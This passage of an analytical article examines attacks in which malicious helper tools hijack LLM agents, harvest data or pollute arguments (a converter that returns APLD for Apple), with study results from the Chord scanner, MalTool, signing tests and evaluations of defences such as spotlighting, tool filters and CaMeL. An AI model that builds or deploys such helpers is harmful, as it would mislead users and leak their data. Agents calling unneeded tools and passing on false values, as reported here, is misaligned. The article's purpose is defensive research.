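4. The developer is responsible for that mistake, and the remedy is the usual care over dependencies.

Microsoft advises companies to treat every MCP server as a production dependency, keep an inventory of approved publishers, and name an owner for each third-party server.

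The usual checks may not reveal a malicious helper. If the harmful logic runs on the attacker's server, a developer could read every line of a converter's installed code and find nothing wrong.

The three conditions that Hu and colleagues set for a malicious tool attack help to test both arguments. The objection is strongest on the first condition, that a user installs the tool, because a malicious helper enters in much the same way as a malicious package and the same precautions apply. However, the person who adds the tool may not be a developer. Claude and ChatGPT both have directories from which ordinary users can add tools, and few of those users could review a tool's code even if they had it.

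The second condition is that the agent selects the tool. In conventional software, a programmer writes the line that calls a package, and a reviewer can search for that line. The model instead generates the call to Company2Ticker during a task, based partly on text the attacker wrote, so the developer can't list in advance the tasks in which the helper will run.

The third condition is harmful behaviour in the tool's code. A converter that relays APLD from a server doesn't clearly meet it, since the installed code does nothing unusual. To cover argument pollution, the condition has to include the server. This supports the reply, but the problem isn't unique to agents. The code of a conventional program that relied on a malicious exchange-rate service would also look harmless.

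The second condition therefore separates a malicious helper from an ordinary dependency more clearly than the third. A programmer chose to rely on the exchange-rate service for that value, whereas the model made the equivalent choice in the Apple example. The developer is still responsible for which tools enter the pool, but that responsibility doesn't provide a way to inspect a stranger's server.

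### What scanning can find

Hu and colleagues suggest that platforms could check tools before distributing them, as a first line of defence. Some checks look for injected instructions in a tool's name and description, but a malicious converter can have an accurate name and description that contain none. Platforms can also read the code or run it in an isolated environment to see what it does, but they can't read it if the developer offers the tool only as a remote service.

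To test the code checks, the researchers built MalTool, a system in which a language model writes malicious tools and a separate program verifies that each tool works and differs from earlier ones. MalTool produced 1,300 stand-alone malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 harmful behaviours. With closed commercial models, a successful tool cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents on average. The models' safety training didn't prevent them from writing the tools.

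Hu and colleagues also collected 10,573 real tools from three public platforms. They hid malicious functions in 5,727 of them and kept the other 4,846 as harmless examples. They tested several detection systems, including the general malware service VirusTotal and scanners that Cisco, Tencent and Ant Group made for agent tools. The systems had high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

False alarms are a serious problem on a large platform. Suppose 20 of 20,000 tools are malicious, and a scanner catches 80 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the honest tools. These figures are invented, except for the size of the platform. The scanner would flag 16 malicious tools and 999 honest ones, so reviewers would have to clear about 62 honest tools for every malicious one they found.

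A malicious helper could be harder to catch than the tools in this test. Those tools contained code that a scanner can look for, such as code for stealing passwords, deleting files or taking over a processor, but a helper can return a false ticker without any such code.

A scanner could instead compare a tool's behavior with its description, but a mismatch alone would be weak evidence of an attack. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of MCP tool descriptions, found that they often misrepresent or omit important details, so many mismatches would come from careless authors.

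### What the directories require

Both Anthropic and OpenAI forbid tools in their directories from interfering with other tools. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy, as of August 2026, bars tools from interfering with Claude's calls to other tools unless the user wants them to. It also requires a tool's description to "precisely match actual functionality" and allows the tool to collect only the data it needs.

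OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* set similar rules for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, which share a directory of plugins (packages that can include MCP tools). A plugin's text must not manipulate how the model selects or uses other plugins' tools. Each tool must also work on its own and not instruct the model to call another plugin.

A helper would break both sets of rules if its description included an instruction to call it before another company's tool. Company2Ticker is a harder case because its description doesn't need to mention any other tool, and converting names to tickers is a real service. If it also requested the user's net worth, a reviewer could see that the data was unnecessary. If it requested only a company name but returned APLD for Apple, it would still break the rules, but a reviewer couldn't tell from the description.

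To find the false value, someone has to call the tool and check its answer. By November 2026, Anthropic was scanning submitted MCP servers automatically and listing them by default as "Community" connectors. Reviewers test how each tool functions only when a server goes forward for "Verified" status. One criterion is that every tool returns a successful response to valid input. A response of APLD would meet that criterion unless the reviewer also checked the ticker. Anthropic doesn't ask for the server's source code in any of the ten steps of its submission form.

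In April 2026, Anthropic said the most common problem, behind 30 percent of rejections, was missing labels that state whether a tool only reads data or can also change or delete it. A ticker converter can truthfully carry the read-only label, which allows Claude to run it without asking the user each time.

OpenAI requires more evidence about the developer. According to its *Plugin submission errors*, a developer must verify their identity, prove control of the server's domain, and pass a scan of the server's tools. The developer also supplies five test cases in which the plugin should work and three in which it shouldn't. A helper that returns false values only on certain subjects could pass all eight, especially since the developer chooses them.

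OpenAI also freezes the descriptions it has reviewed. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why an edited description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT. A reply explained that ChatGPT uses a reviewed snapshot. A new description needs a new review. For tools in this directory, the snapshot keeps d₁ equal to d₀.

The snapshot doesn't freeze the tool's answers. Calls still go to the developer's live server, according to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, another thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A reply in *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission* advises developers to resubmit even when they change only the systems behind the server, but an attacker has no reason to follow that advice.

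Both companies also restrict tools that could turn a false value into a financial loss. Anthropic doesn't normally accept tools that execute financial transactions, and OpenAI prohibits plugins that execute investment trades. A malicious converter could still corrupt a price lookup, but the same directory shouldn't contain a tool that places an order based on the false price.

These rules apply only within the directories. A Claude user can connect an unlisted server as a custom connector, and a developer building an agent with LangChain can load tools from anywhere.

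### How LangChain and LlamaIndex responded

Li and colleagues reported their findings to LangChain and LlamaIndex and said they would post the responses on their project website. In March 2026, a month after the conference, the site showed no response from either. The frameworks' developers may have replied privately or changed their procedures without announcing it.

The agent called a tool from its pool because the tool seemed useful, which the frameworks are designed to allow, so there was no single bug to fix. The paper recommends that frameworks vet their repositories automatically, but it acknowledges that malicious helpers are hard to identify because they often offer useful functions.

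### What signing and pinning prove

A digital signature lets a user check who published a piece of software and whether anyone has altered it since. Users can strengthen this check by accepting only releases signed by the same publisher (pinning the publisher's key) or only one exact release (pinning the version).

Neither method shows that the software is safe. In 2024, investigators found malicious code in maintainer-signed releases of XZ, a widely used compression tool. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, tested the same weakness in MCP tools. They wrote 52 releases with hidden code for leaking data, across five servers that handled documents, databases, web access, code checking and email. Every release had a valid signature and performed its advertised function.

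With signature checks and a pinned publisher key in place, protected data leaked in 114 of 153 attack runs (74.5 percent). In six of those 114 runs, the agent itself passed on the data and would have done so with a benign release too, which leaves 108 leaks attributable to the tools. In one test, the only change to a signed release was an update to a compromised dependency, and data leaked in all three runs. The researchers built these attacks, so the rates don't show how often signed tools are malicious.

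Checks before installation caught only some of the releases. After the researchers disguised the code, a scan flagged one of the 52 releases. Running each release three times with decoy data flagged 28 but missed several that stayed inactive until a later call or a particular input.

Aun and colleagues studied leaks, so their results apply more directly to harvesting than to argument pollution, but signatures have the same limits in both cases. An attacker who publishes Company2Ticker can sign it, and the signature will be valid whatever ticker the tool returns.

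| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who published this exact release | Whether the publisher is honest |
| Pinned publisher key | That updates come from the same publisher | Whether an update adds harmful code |
| Pinned version | That the installed package hasn't changed | What a remote server returns |
| Pinned tool definition | That the description and arguments haven't changed | Whether the tool's answers are true |

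*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft recommends the last of these checks. A central registry stores each tool's approved definition and raises an alert if the definition changes. This would catch the altered description in the finance example, but not a converter that began returning APLD while keeping its original description.

Version pinning is most useful when the whole tool runs locally. If Company2Ticker contains its own lookup table, a developer can check the entry for Apple and know that it won't change while the version is pinned. But if the tool gets its answers from a server, they can change even if the pinned package doesn't.

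### Known cases

Malicious agent tools have also appeared outside the laboratory. Aun and colleagues cite an October 2026 post by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, about backdoored copies of legitimate agent extensions. Microsoft writes that in 2026 attackers used the techniques in its finance example against a growing range of company agents, though it names no victim and presents the example as a pattern rather than a single incident.

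The server in that example resembles a helper because it offers to check bank details. But the attack relied on hidden instructions and stole data. It wasn't a predecessor hijack with argument pollution, because it didn't return a false value for another tool to use. The backdoored extensions aren't an example either, at least as Aun and colleagues describe them.

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured what share of the tools in public repositories is malicious. Hu and colleagues created their malicious tools themselves and treated the real tools they collected as harmless. Li and colleagues tested whether legitimate tools could become victims, and they didn't search the repositories for malicious helpers. Neither study therefore gives a value for P(loaded), the first term in the probability of argument pollution.

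Reported incidents may also undercount this attack. A tool that steals data has to send it out, and a security team may notice the connection to an unfamiliar address. A converter normally contacts its own server, so returning a false ticker creates no unusual connection. A user who lost money on the resulting advice might blame the model rather than the converter.

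## How often the attack works in tests

Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord that attacks legitimate tools to test whether they can become victims once a malicious helper is in the pool. They ran it on 66 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex and describe 75 percent of them as vulnerable.

That figure covers helpers that run either before or after the victim tool, and it only requires the agent to call the helper. A helper that ran first polluted the victim tool's input at least once for 53 percent of the tools.

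### How Chord tests a tool

Chord uses language models both to prepare an attack and to try it out. It tests each tool in stages:

1. A model reads the tool's description and writes user requests that should require the tool.
2. A model writes two candidate helpers, one meant to run before the tool and one meant to run after it.
3. A test agent works through five requests with each helper, starting afresh every time. Chord records whether the agent called the helper in the intended position.
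4. If it did, Chord runs new rounds to see whether the helper receives data related to the task. There are five rounds for each kind of data.
5. Chord runs five more rounds to see whether the helper can pollute the victim tool's input or output.

If the agent called a helper in fewer than three of the five rounds at the third stage, Chord revised the helper and tried again. According to the preprint by Li and colleagues, only four tools triggered a revision, so revisions can't explain most of the results. GPT-4o wrote the requests and the helpers and was also the default model in the test agents.

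The researchers collected 281 tools between October 2024 and March 2025, 166 from LangChain and 115 from LlamaIndex. They excluded tools that required a paid account or a complex set-up, such as the Shopify tool, which needs a working online store. That left 37 tools from LangChain and 29 from LlamaIndex.

Chord carries out each attack rather than predicting from a tool's code whether it would work. It counts a tool as vulnerable to an attack if the attack succeeds in at least one of five rounds. Li and colleagues checked the successes by hand and found no false positives.

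### Results for the 66 tools

The table shows how many tools each attack succeeded on at least once. A tool is included under "Either position" if the attack worked with a helper before it, after it, or both.

| Attack | LangChain (of 37) | LlamaIndex (of 29) | Both (of 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent called the helper first | 25 | 22 | 47 (71%) |
| Helper that ran first harvested data | 25 | 20 | 45 (68%) |
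| Helper that ran first polluted the input | 19 | 16 | 35 (53%) |
| Agent called the helper, either position | 27 | 23 | 50 (76%) |
| Harvesting, either position | 27 | 21 | 48 (73%) |
| Pollution, either position | 22 | 23 | 45 (68%) |

The third row covers argument pollution. Agents called a helper before 47 of the tools, but the helper never polluted the input for 12 of those 47, while harvesting failed for only two.

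Adding the second position raises the number of tools on which the first attack works only from 47 to 50, but it raises the number for pollution from 35 to 45. So for ten tools, pollution succeeded only when a helper altered the output afterwards.

### Being called and changing the input

These counts treat a tool that Chord polluted once in the same way as one that it polluted every time. The project site by Li and colleagues also gives success rates for individual tools. For the 25 LangChain tools in the first row of the table, the unweighted averages are:

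- 98 percent for the agent calling the helper first
- 91 percent for harvesting
- 42 percent for pollution, with a rate of zero for six of the 25 tools

Some of the individual results show how widely pollution varied even when the agent called the helper in every round.

| LangChain tool | Helper called first | Harvesting | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange search | 100% | 100% | 100% |
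| DuckDuckGo search | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Income statements | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Semantic Scholar search | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| Reddit search | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| YouTube search | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Harvesting usually succeeds once the agent calls the helper, because the agent hands over the data in the call itself. Pollution also needs the model to use the answer. Of the four conditions for argument pollution, the hijacking rate covers the second and third, that the agent calls the helper and calls it first. The averages therefore give a rough estimate of the fourth, that the model believes the answer:

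P(believed, if first) ≈ 0.42 / 0.98 ≈ 0.43.

So the model appears to have passed on the false value a little less than half the time. This estimate is approximate because the two rates come from separate rounds. The paper doesn't specify whether a round counts as polluted when the victim tool's input changes or only when its result does.

The average is similar for ticker converters, the kind of helper in the Apple example. Across the eight financial tools tested with one, pollution succeeded in 20 to 60 percent of rounds, averaging 46 percent. A user whose agent had loaded such a converter might therefore get the wrong company about as often as the right one, at least with GPT-4o and requests like those in the test.

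The LangChain averages leave out the 12 tools for which agents never called a helper first. Counting those tools as zeros lowers the hijacking average to 66 percent and the pollution average to 28 percent. The higher averages cover only the tools that Chord had already found a way to attack, while the lower ones cover all the LangChain tools it tried.

The number of rounds behind each rate also varies. The paper defines a success rate as a share of five rounds, so every rate should be a multiple of 20 percent, but eight of the 25 pollution rates are 25, 33, 50 or 75 percent. Some rounds must be missing from those calculations, perhaps because the agent hit an error or never called the helper. Counting the missing rounds as failures would lower the average pollution rate only slightly, from 42 to about 39 percent.

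### Repeat tests gave lower rates

Li and colleagues later picked ten of the 50 vulnerable tools at random and attacked them again with the same helpers, as a baseline for testing defences. With no defence in place, agents called the helper first in 77.8 percent of rounds, harvesting succeeded in 49.4 percent, and pollution succeeded in 17.7 percent.

Those rates are well below the averages on the project site. One likely reason is that the researchers drew the ten tools from those for which an attack had already worked. Some of those earlier successes would have been lucky, so a second attempt would tend to succeed less often. The sample may also have included a tool or two for which only a helper in the second position had worked. Ten tools are also few enough for chance to matter. Rounds are missing here too, since neither 77.8 nor 17.7 percent corresponds to a whole number of rounds out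 of 50.

Larger tests of single tools gave lower hijacking rates than those on the project site. For LangChain's Wikipedia tool, the site gives a rate of 100 percent. When the researchers tried many more requests, the rate was 56.9 percent (which matches 33 successes in 58 rounds), and it rose to 73.7 percent after they revised the helper. For LlamaIndex's Wolfram Alpha tool, which answers factual and mathematical questions, the site gives 80 percent, while the larger test gave 48.7 percent before revision and 65.9 percent after it.

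In the comparison between models, GPT-4o agents called the helper first in 75.2 percent of runs, which also fits these lower figures. About 75 percent seems a reasonable estimate of the hijacking rate for GPT-4o on tools that Chord can attack, and 98 percent seems optimistic. For pollution, the evidence supports a range of about 18 to 42 percent.

The results also depend on the helper. In a sample of Chord's output in the paper's appendix, a helper polluted a search tool for research papers in one of five rounds. On the project site, the figure for the same tool with a different helper is 80 percent. A model writes a new helper each time Chord runs, so some of the variation between tools may come from differences between helpers.

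### What one success in five means

The one-in-five threshold is lenient if the question is how often the attack works. Suppose that pollution succeeds with probability p in each round, independently of the other rounds. The probability that Chord counts the tool as vulnerable is then

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in five attempts is 41 percent. Chord also tests each tool with a helper in the second position, which adds five more attempts. If the chance is 10 percent there as well, the probability of at least one success rises to 65 percent. Many tools that resist pollution nine times out of ten would therefore appear among the 45.

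A stricter threshold would change the results for input pollution much more than those for hijacking. If an attack had to succeed in at least half of the rounds, all 25 LangChain tools would still count as hijacked by a helper that runs first, because the lowest hijacking rate among them is 80 percent. The number with polluted inputs would fall from 19 to 10.

The lenient threshold is still reasonable. Security researchers usually call software vulnerable if they can exploit it once, because an attacker can often try again. A malicious converter in a popular repository might run thousands of times, and a one-in-five success rate would then give the attacker hundreds of polluted results. Li and colleagues also describe their count as a lower bound, because an attacker with more time might succeed where Chord's automatic attempts failed.

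Five rounds are also too few to show that a tool is safe. If pollution succeeds 30 percent of the time, 17 percent of five-round tests will still show no successes. If it succeeds 45 percent of the time, about one test in 20 will show none. A result of two successes in five is just as imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 85 percent. The averages across many tools are more informative than the result for any single tool.

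Whether the attack succeeds depends on the model and the helper as well as the victim tool, though the word "vulnerable" can also suggest that the weakness lies in the victim tool alone. A victim tool that takes an unusual input gives a helper an opening, but the count for the same 37 LangChain tools would probably have been different with Llama-4-Scout, which called the helpers far less often.

### Which tools and tasks the tests covered

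The 66 tested tools are 23 percent of the 281 that Li and colleagues collected, and they aren't a random sample, so the 75 percent figure is weak evidence about the other 215. The share of vulnerable tools across the whole collection could be from 18 percent, if none of those are vulnerable, to 94 percent, if all of them are, though both extremes are unlikely.

The exclusions could bias the result in either direction. A tool for managing an online store probably needs product codes, order numbers and other inputs that a helper could offer to prepare, which would make the tool an easier target. But a company that charges for its service may have put more work into the tool's description and inputs. The excluded tools probably include some for which a false argument would be expensive.

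Several of the tested tools are also near-duplicates, so the 66 tools provide fewer than 66 independent pieces of evidence. LangChain has two tools each for the search services DuckDuckGo, Tavily and SearchApi, and each of the six has its own row in the results. The two DuckDuckGo tools have identical rates in all three columns. The eight financial tools all take a ticker as input and use almost the same helper.

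GPT-4o wrote the requests, using each tool's description and instructions to write requests that the tool would help to answer. This is a sensible way to test a tool, but the resulting rates apply only to tasks that call for the victim tool. If 5 percent of a user's requests involved financial news (an invented figure) and pollution succeeded in 42 percent of those, the converter would corrupt about 2 percent of all the user's requests.

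Real requests may also be vaguer than the generated ones, which were supposed to include enough information to act on. Real users often leave out details and add them later. A vague request could lead an agent to use more helpers or to ask the user for the missing details.

Another limitation is the small pool of tools. The paper describes each Chord test as involving the target tool and a helper written specially for it, and mentions no other tools. An agent in ordinary use might have dozens. It could look up a ticker with a web search, or with a legitimate converter if it had one, and an agent that uses tool search might never load the malicious helper's description. Each of these possibilities would lower the hijacking rate for a given target tool.

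A larger pool would also give a general-purpose helper more tools to attack. A helper posing as a JSON checker that works on one tool in a small pool might work on ten in a large one. The rate per victim tool could then fall while the number of polluted calls rose. Chord wasn't designed to measure this, because it writes a separate helper for each target.

### Figures that don't agree

Of the 66 tools, 50 were hijacked, and of those, 48 were open to harvesting and 45 to pollution. The paper's introduction gives the last two results as 72 and 68 percent of the hijacked tools, but those percentages are shares of all 66 tools. The correct shares of the hijacked tools are 96 and 90 percent, so the mistake makes the attack look weaker than it was in the tests.

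The discrepancy is larger for LlamaIndex. The paper reports 22 tools for which agents called a helper first, but the project site by Li and colleagues lists 27. The site also lists 21 tools with polluted inputs, compared with 16 in the paper. The preprint's appendix contains the same 27 rows, so the mismatch isn't just a mistake on the website. For LangChain, the site and the paper agree on the number of hijacked and polluted tools in both positions.

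If the longer list is correct and all its rows belong to the 29 tools tested, the paper's totals are too low. Combining the lists for the two positions gives 28 hijacked LlamaIndex tools instead of 23. The total number of hijacked tools would rise from 50 to 55, or 83 percent of the 66 tools, and the number open to pollution would rise from 45 to 50. Neither the paper nor the site explains the difference. Until the researchers do, it is safer to treat the LlamaIndex counts as approximate and rely more on the LangChain counts.

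The LangChain list, however, doesn't include YahooFinanceNews, the tool that the paper uses to explain how a ticker converter works. This is surprising because agents called the converter first about half the time in the larger test of that tool. At that rate, the chance of seeing no success in five rounds is only 3 percent. LlamaIndex's stock news tool is listed, with a hijacking rate of 100 percent and a pollution rate of 60 percent.

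Chord never polluted the search words for YouTube search, the paper's lead demonstration. The tool is counted among the 45 open to pollution only because a different helper altered its output in every round.

These discrepancies don't undermine the basic finding. Even the lower counts include dozens of tools for which an agent called a helper it didn't need, and Li and colleagues checked those cases by hand. But the exact percentages are less reliable than their precision suggests.

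### Reruns and replications

Other researchers have rerun part of the work. The Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) invites authors to submit the code and data behind their papers (artifacts) for independent evaluation. secartifacts' *Results* for 2026 show that *Les Dissonances* received all three available badges, including "Reproduced", which 70 of the 114 evaluated artifacts earned. This badge means independent evaluators used the artifact to reproduce a paper's key claims, according to *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*.

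This is useful evidence that the code works, but it is a limited test of the success rates. NDSS's *Call for Artifacts* has evaluators follow the authors' own instructions and says the experiments should take no more than a day. For Chord, Li and colleagues supplied stored tool results and model responses so that evaluators could run the tests without paying for new ones. A run that uses the stored responses repeats the original agents' choices, so it can't show whether a new set of agents would choose the same way.

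The authors also choose which claims the evaluators check. Here they chose three: that the demonstrations work, that Chord can attack a LangChain tool and measure the success rate, and that the attacks still work against existing defences. The 75 percent figure wasn't among them. The supplied evaluation scripts cover LangChain but not LlamaIndex, so the badge doesn't help resolve the mismatch in the LlamaIndex counts.

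ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, uses the word "replicated" for a stronger result, one that another team obtains without the original authors' materials. The blog post *We Faked a Tool* comes closest to this for Chord. It reports that the hijacking and pollution rates from its own version of the scanner matched the paper's ranges.

However, the post gives no rates and doesn't name the tools or say how many there were. The paper's pollution rates run from 0 to 100 percent, so almost any result would fall within that range. The post also reports that most helpers needed three to five rounds of revision, whereas only four tools in the original study needed any. That suggests the two versions of Chord behaved differently, even if the final rates were similar. The post says it substituted GPT-4o for the researchers' own model, but they also used GPT-4o.

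The post's single demonstration is a weak test of the version of the attack in the Apple example. The helper's description included an instruction to call it first, so the agent may have just been following that instruction. The helper then returned Apple's ticker with several negative search words attached, which isn't a valid ticker, and a tool that looks up companies by ticker could well reject it. The post also describes its examples as illustrative, so it is unclear whether the demonstration shows a recorded run.

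There appears to be no other published replication. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues say that MCP tools and agent skills are also vulnerable, but they give no success rates for either.

The WebMCP experiments by Lee and colleagues provide some independent evidence on newer models. The malicious tool that succeeded in 59 percent of runs was one of two that they presented as necessary for a legitimate tool. Agents called the other, which made a similar claim in different words, in only 13 percent of runs on average, ranging from 0 to 30 percent across the three models. Lee and colleagues label this second condition differently in their text and results table, so the 13 percent figure should be treated with some caution. If it is right, a hijacking rate measured with one description may not hold for another, even when both tools claim the same role. The experiments counted calls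 to the malicious tool but didn't test whether a false value reached the legitimate one.

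## Which defences can stop it

Most defences for LLM agents check for something out of place, such as an instruction in a tool's output or a tool that the task doesn't need. Li and colleagues argue that existing defences miss their malicious helpers because they built the helpers to fit the task. For example, the converter offers a relevant service, and APLD, the wrong ticker it returns for Apple, is a valid ticker with no instruction in it. To stop the attack, a defence would have to keep the agent from calling the converter, detect that APLD isn't Apple's ticker, or limit what the agent can do with it.

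### Checking tool outputs for instructions

Spotlighting marks the text a tool returns and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it. In the version Li and colleagues tested, the agent's program put delimiters before and after each tool output. A model that ignores all instructions in the output can still send APLD to YahooFinance, because it uses APLD as data.

Injection detectors are separate models that classify text as safe or an attack. The detector in these tests classified most of the helpers' outputs as safe.

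A sanitiser removes suspicious content instead of only flagging it. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested as a sanitiser a language model that receives the user's task and each tool output, and cleans the output before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the sanitiser cut the attack success rate from 57.7 percent to zero. The agent completed 74.1 percent of tasks when there was no attack, down from 83.0 percent without the sanitiser.

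The sanitiser did less well on Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated tasks, where it cut the attack success rate from 68.8 to 16.3 percent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues explain that some of the attack tools did harmless things or returned harmless-looking outputs, which the sanitiser leaves alone by design. The benchmark counts any call to such a tool as a successful attack, so the 16.3 percent probably overstates the harm. But the sanitiser would also let through a four-letter ticker returned by a converter, because that output looks harmless too.

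A sanitiser has one advantage over an ordinary detector, which is that it receives both the user's question and the tool's answer, so it could in principle detect that APLD doesn't match Apple. A developer could instruct it to check facts as well as remove attacks. It would then need the right ticker, which is easy to get for Apple and much harder for a small company.

### Removing tools and data that the task doesn't need

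A tool filter acts before the agent starts work. A language model reads the user's request and removes the tools it considers unnecessary, so the agent never sees their descriptions. An argument minimiser acts later, removing any data from a call that the tool doesn't need for the task. Li and colleagues based their minimiser on an earlier system called AirGapAgent.

They tested two defences, spotlighting and an injection detector, on the ten tools from the repeat test described earlier. The table shows average attack success rates for helpers that ran before the victim tool.

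| Defence | Agent called the helper first | Harvesting | Pollution of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 49.42% | 17.65% |
| Spotlighting | 60.46% | 59.00% | 18.60% |
| Injection detector | 76.92% | 50.00% | 20.00% |
| Tool filter | 67.44% | 51.06% | 12.90% |
| Argument minimiser | 65.62% | 54.90% | 11.11% |

Some of these differences are hard to explain as effects of the defences. Spotlighting had the lowest hijacking rate, although it acts on tool outputs and the agent decides to call the helper before the helper returns anything. The minimiser is meant to limit data leaks, yet harvesting was slightly more common with it than without it.

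Chance could explain all of this. Each set-up had at most 50 rounds, and the rates exclude some of them. A pollution rate of 17.65 percent, for example, matches 6 successes in 34 rounds. The 95 percent confidence interval for that result runs from about 8 to 34 percent, which includes all four rates with a defence. The researchers would have needed about 230 rounds per set-up to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a defence that halved pollution. Even the 17-percentage-point drop in hijacking with spotlighting would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if all 50 rounds counted.

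Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, similarly notes that a test with 43 attack scenarios would have needed 62 per set-up to detect a fall in attack success from 60 to 35 percent. Shaw therefore treats the lack of a significant difference as a sign of too little data, not as evidence that a defence had no effect.

In the ten-tool test, none of the four defences came close to preventing the hijack. Under every defence, agents still called the helper first in at least 60 percent of rounds, and pollution succeeded at least occasionally. The test can't rank the defences or rule out a moderate benefit from any of them.

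Li and colleagues consider the tool filter the most effective of the four. The clearest support is that it reduced hijacking from 73.3 to 56.5 percent when the helper ran after the victim tool. But it sometimes removed legitimate tools. When a user asked for stock prices, it removed both the helper and DuckDuckGo search, probably because the model classified a search engine as unnecessary for that request. Li and colleagues report that an attacker can also get past the filter by changing the helper's description.

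Larger tests confirm that filtering reduces the share of tasks agents complete. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that a tool filter cut attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7 to 6.8 percent, but task completion when there was no attack fell from 83.0 to 73.1 percent. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested a filter with Qwen3-max on the same benchmark and found that task completion fell from 66.3 to 48.3 percent.

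A filter is meant to remove unnecessary tools, but a ticker converter often appears necessary. Removing Company2Ticker from a task about Apple could be reasonable if the agent can supply the ticker without it, but there is less reason to remove it when the company is obscure.

Minimisers work better when the attacker wants data that has nothing to do with the task. The one that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 57.7 to 18.2 percent, mainly by removing personal information and other irrelevant details. It also removed some information that the tasks needed, and the completion rate without an attack fell to 70.0 percent. In Li and colleagues' tests, the helpers requested data that fitted the user's query, so the minimiser had no clear basis for removing it.

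In the Apple example, a minimiser might strip the user's net worth from the call to Company2Ticker, but it would have to leave the company name, and it wouldn't change the tool's answer. The minimiser that Bhagwatkar and colleagues built also uses the tool's description, which the attacker wrote, to decide what to keep.

### Planning before any tool runs

Some agents decide which tools to run before they read any tool's output. A malicious output then can't add steps to the task. Li and colleagues write such a plan as

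p = Planner(s₀, D),

where s₀ is the user's prompt and D, as before, is the set of tool descriptions. Their objection is that D includes the malicious helper's description, so the planner can include the helper from the start. They tested one system of this kind, IsolateGPT, and only argued about another, CaMeL. They also tested ACE, which plans without reading the descriptions.

IsolateGPT uses a language model as its planner and runs each tool in a separate compartment. Tools can exchange data only through defined interfaces, and the user must authorise one tool's access to another's data. This protects well against a tool that tries to read another tool's data directly, but a malicious helper doesn't need to do that because it receives the data as part of the plan.

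In the test of IsolateGPT, a user asked for fares from two ride services. The malicious tool was described as adding tax and tips to the fare from one of them, MetroHail. Over ten runs with GPT-4o, the planner consistently placed the malicious tool right after MetroHail, making this a successor attack. A helper that runs first would also reach the planner through its description, so IsolateGPT would probably include it in the plan too, but Li and colleagues didn't report testing this.

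ACE avoids the objection at the planning stage. It first writes an abstract plan from the user's prompt alone, without looking at the available tools. For example, the plan might contain a step for estimating a MetroHail fare. ACE then matches each step to a real tool with a similar description, and checks the resulting plan before running it.

Li and colleagues attacked the matching stage with a tool that offered the same service as MetroHail. ACE always chose the malicious tool. ACE's restrictions on return types didn't help, because the malicious tool could return the same type of data as the legitimate one.

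That test shows that ACE is vulnerable to tool competition, but it provides little evidence about predecessor hijacking. Under ACE, the model writes its plan without reading the helper's description, so the description can't add a step to the plan. ACE might therefore exclude a tool that offers to format ordinary search words, since few plans would include such a step. But a plan to find news about Apple could well include converting the company's name into a ticker, and ACE could then match that step to Company2Ticker. Li and colleagues' conclusion that ACE can't prevent XTHP is too broad, because ACE might exclude some helpers that run first.

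Another practical drawback of ACE is that its abstract plan may contain a step that no tool in the pool can perform. The agent then has to stop or find another way.

CaMeL uses a privileged model to plan the task from the user's request and a quarantined model to process untrusted data. The quarantined model can't change the plan. A custom interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each value came from.

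In tests by Li, Cao and Xiao, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL with any of four models, which supports this design as a defence against instructions in tool outputs. On MCPTox, where attacks come through tool descriptions, they still succeeded 12.3 percent of the time with Qwen3-max, down from 38.1 percent without a defence. The weaker result on MCPTox fits the objection that a planner can read a malicious description, although the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

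In these tests, a Qwen3-max agent defended by CaMeL completed 43.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks when not under attack, compared with 66.3 percent for the undefended agent. It also took almost 13 times as long on a subset of 200 tasks. These figures come from the developers of a competing defence, but CaMeL's published results also show a low completion rate. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite a rate of 53.6 percent with GPT-4o, about 29 percentage points below the undefended agent in their own tests.

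Li and colleagues' objection is about whether CaMeL would call a malicious helper. It leaves open what CaMeL would do with the helper's answer, because CaMeL's interpreter can also apply rules to a value based on its source.

### Tracing where an argument came from

CaMeL attaches tags to each value that record where it came from and who may read it. Systems that track data in this way use information-flow labels. Let src(v) be the set of sources that contributed to a value v. A simple rule would allow a call only if

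src(v) ⊆ A,

where A is the set of sources that the developer accepts for that argument. The sources of APLD are the user's request and Company2Ticker. If A contains only the user and a different converter that the developer trusts, the rule blocks the call, even though the system has no idea what Apple's ticker is.

The rule would also block AAPL from Company2Ticker. It enforces a decision the developer has already made about whom to trust, and a developer who added Company2Ticker to the pool might include it in A without much thought. Labels help more directly against harvesting, because a rule about who may read the user's net worth could keep it from the converter regardless of what the converter returns.

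Tool-Guard, which Shi, Wang and colleagues built to defend against poisoned descriptions, checks sources less strictly. It starts with every tool on one list. When a proposed call looks suspicious, Tool-Guard moves the tool in that call to a second list and has the model plan again, once with each list. The model then considers the suspicious tool without seeing the descriptions on the first list, which may have influenced the original call.

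Before each call, language models make two checks:

- The alignment check covers whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far.
- The suspicion check covers whether the arguments come from the user's request or from earlier tool outputs.

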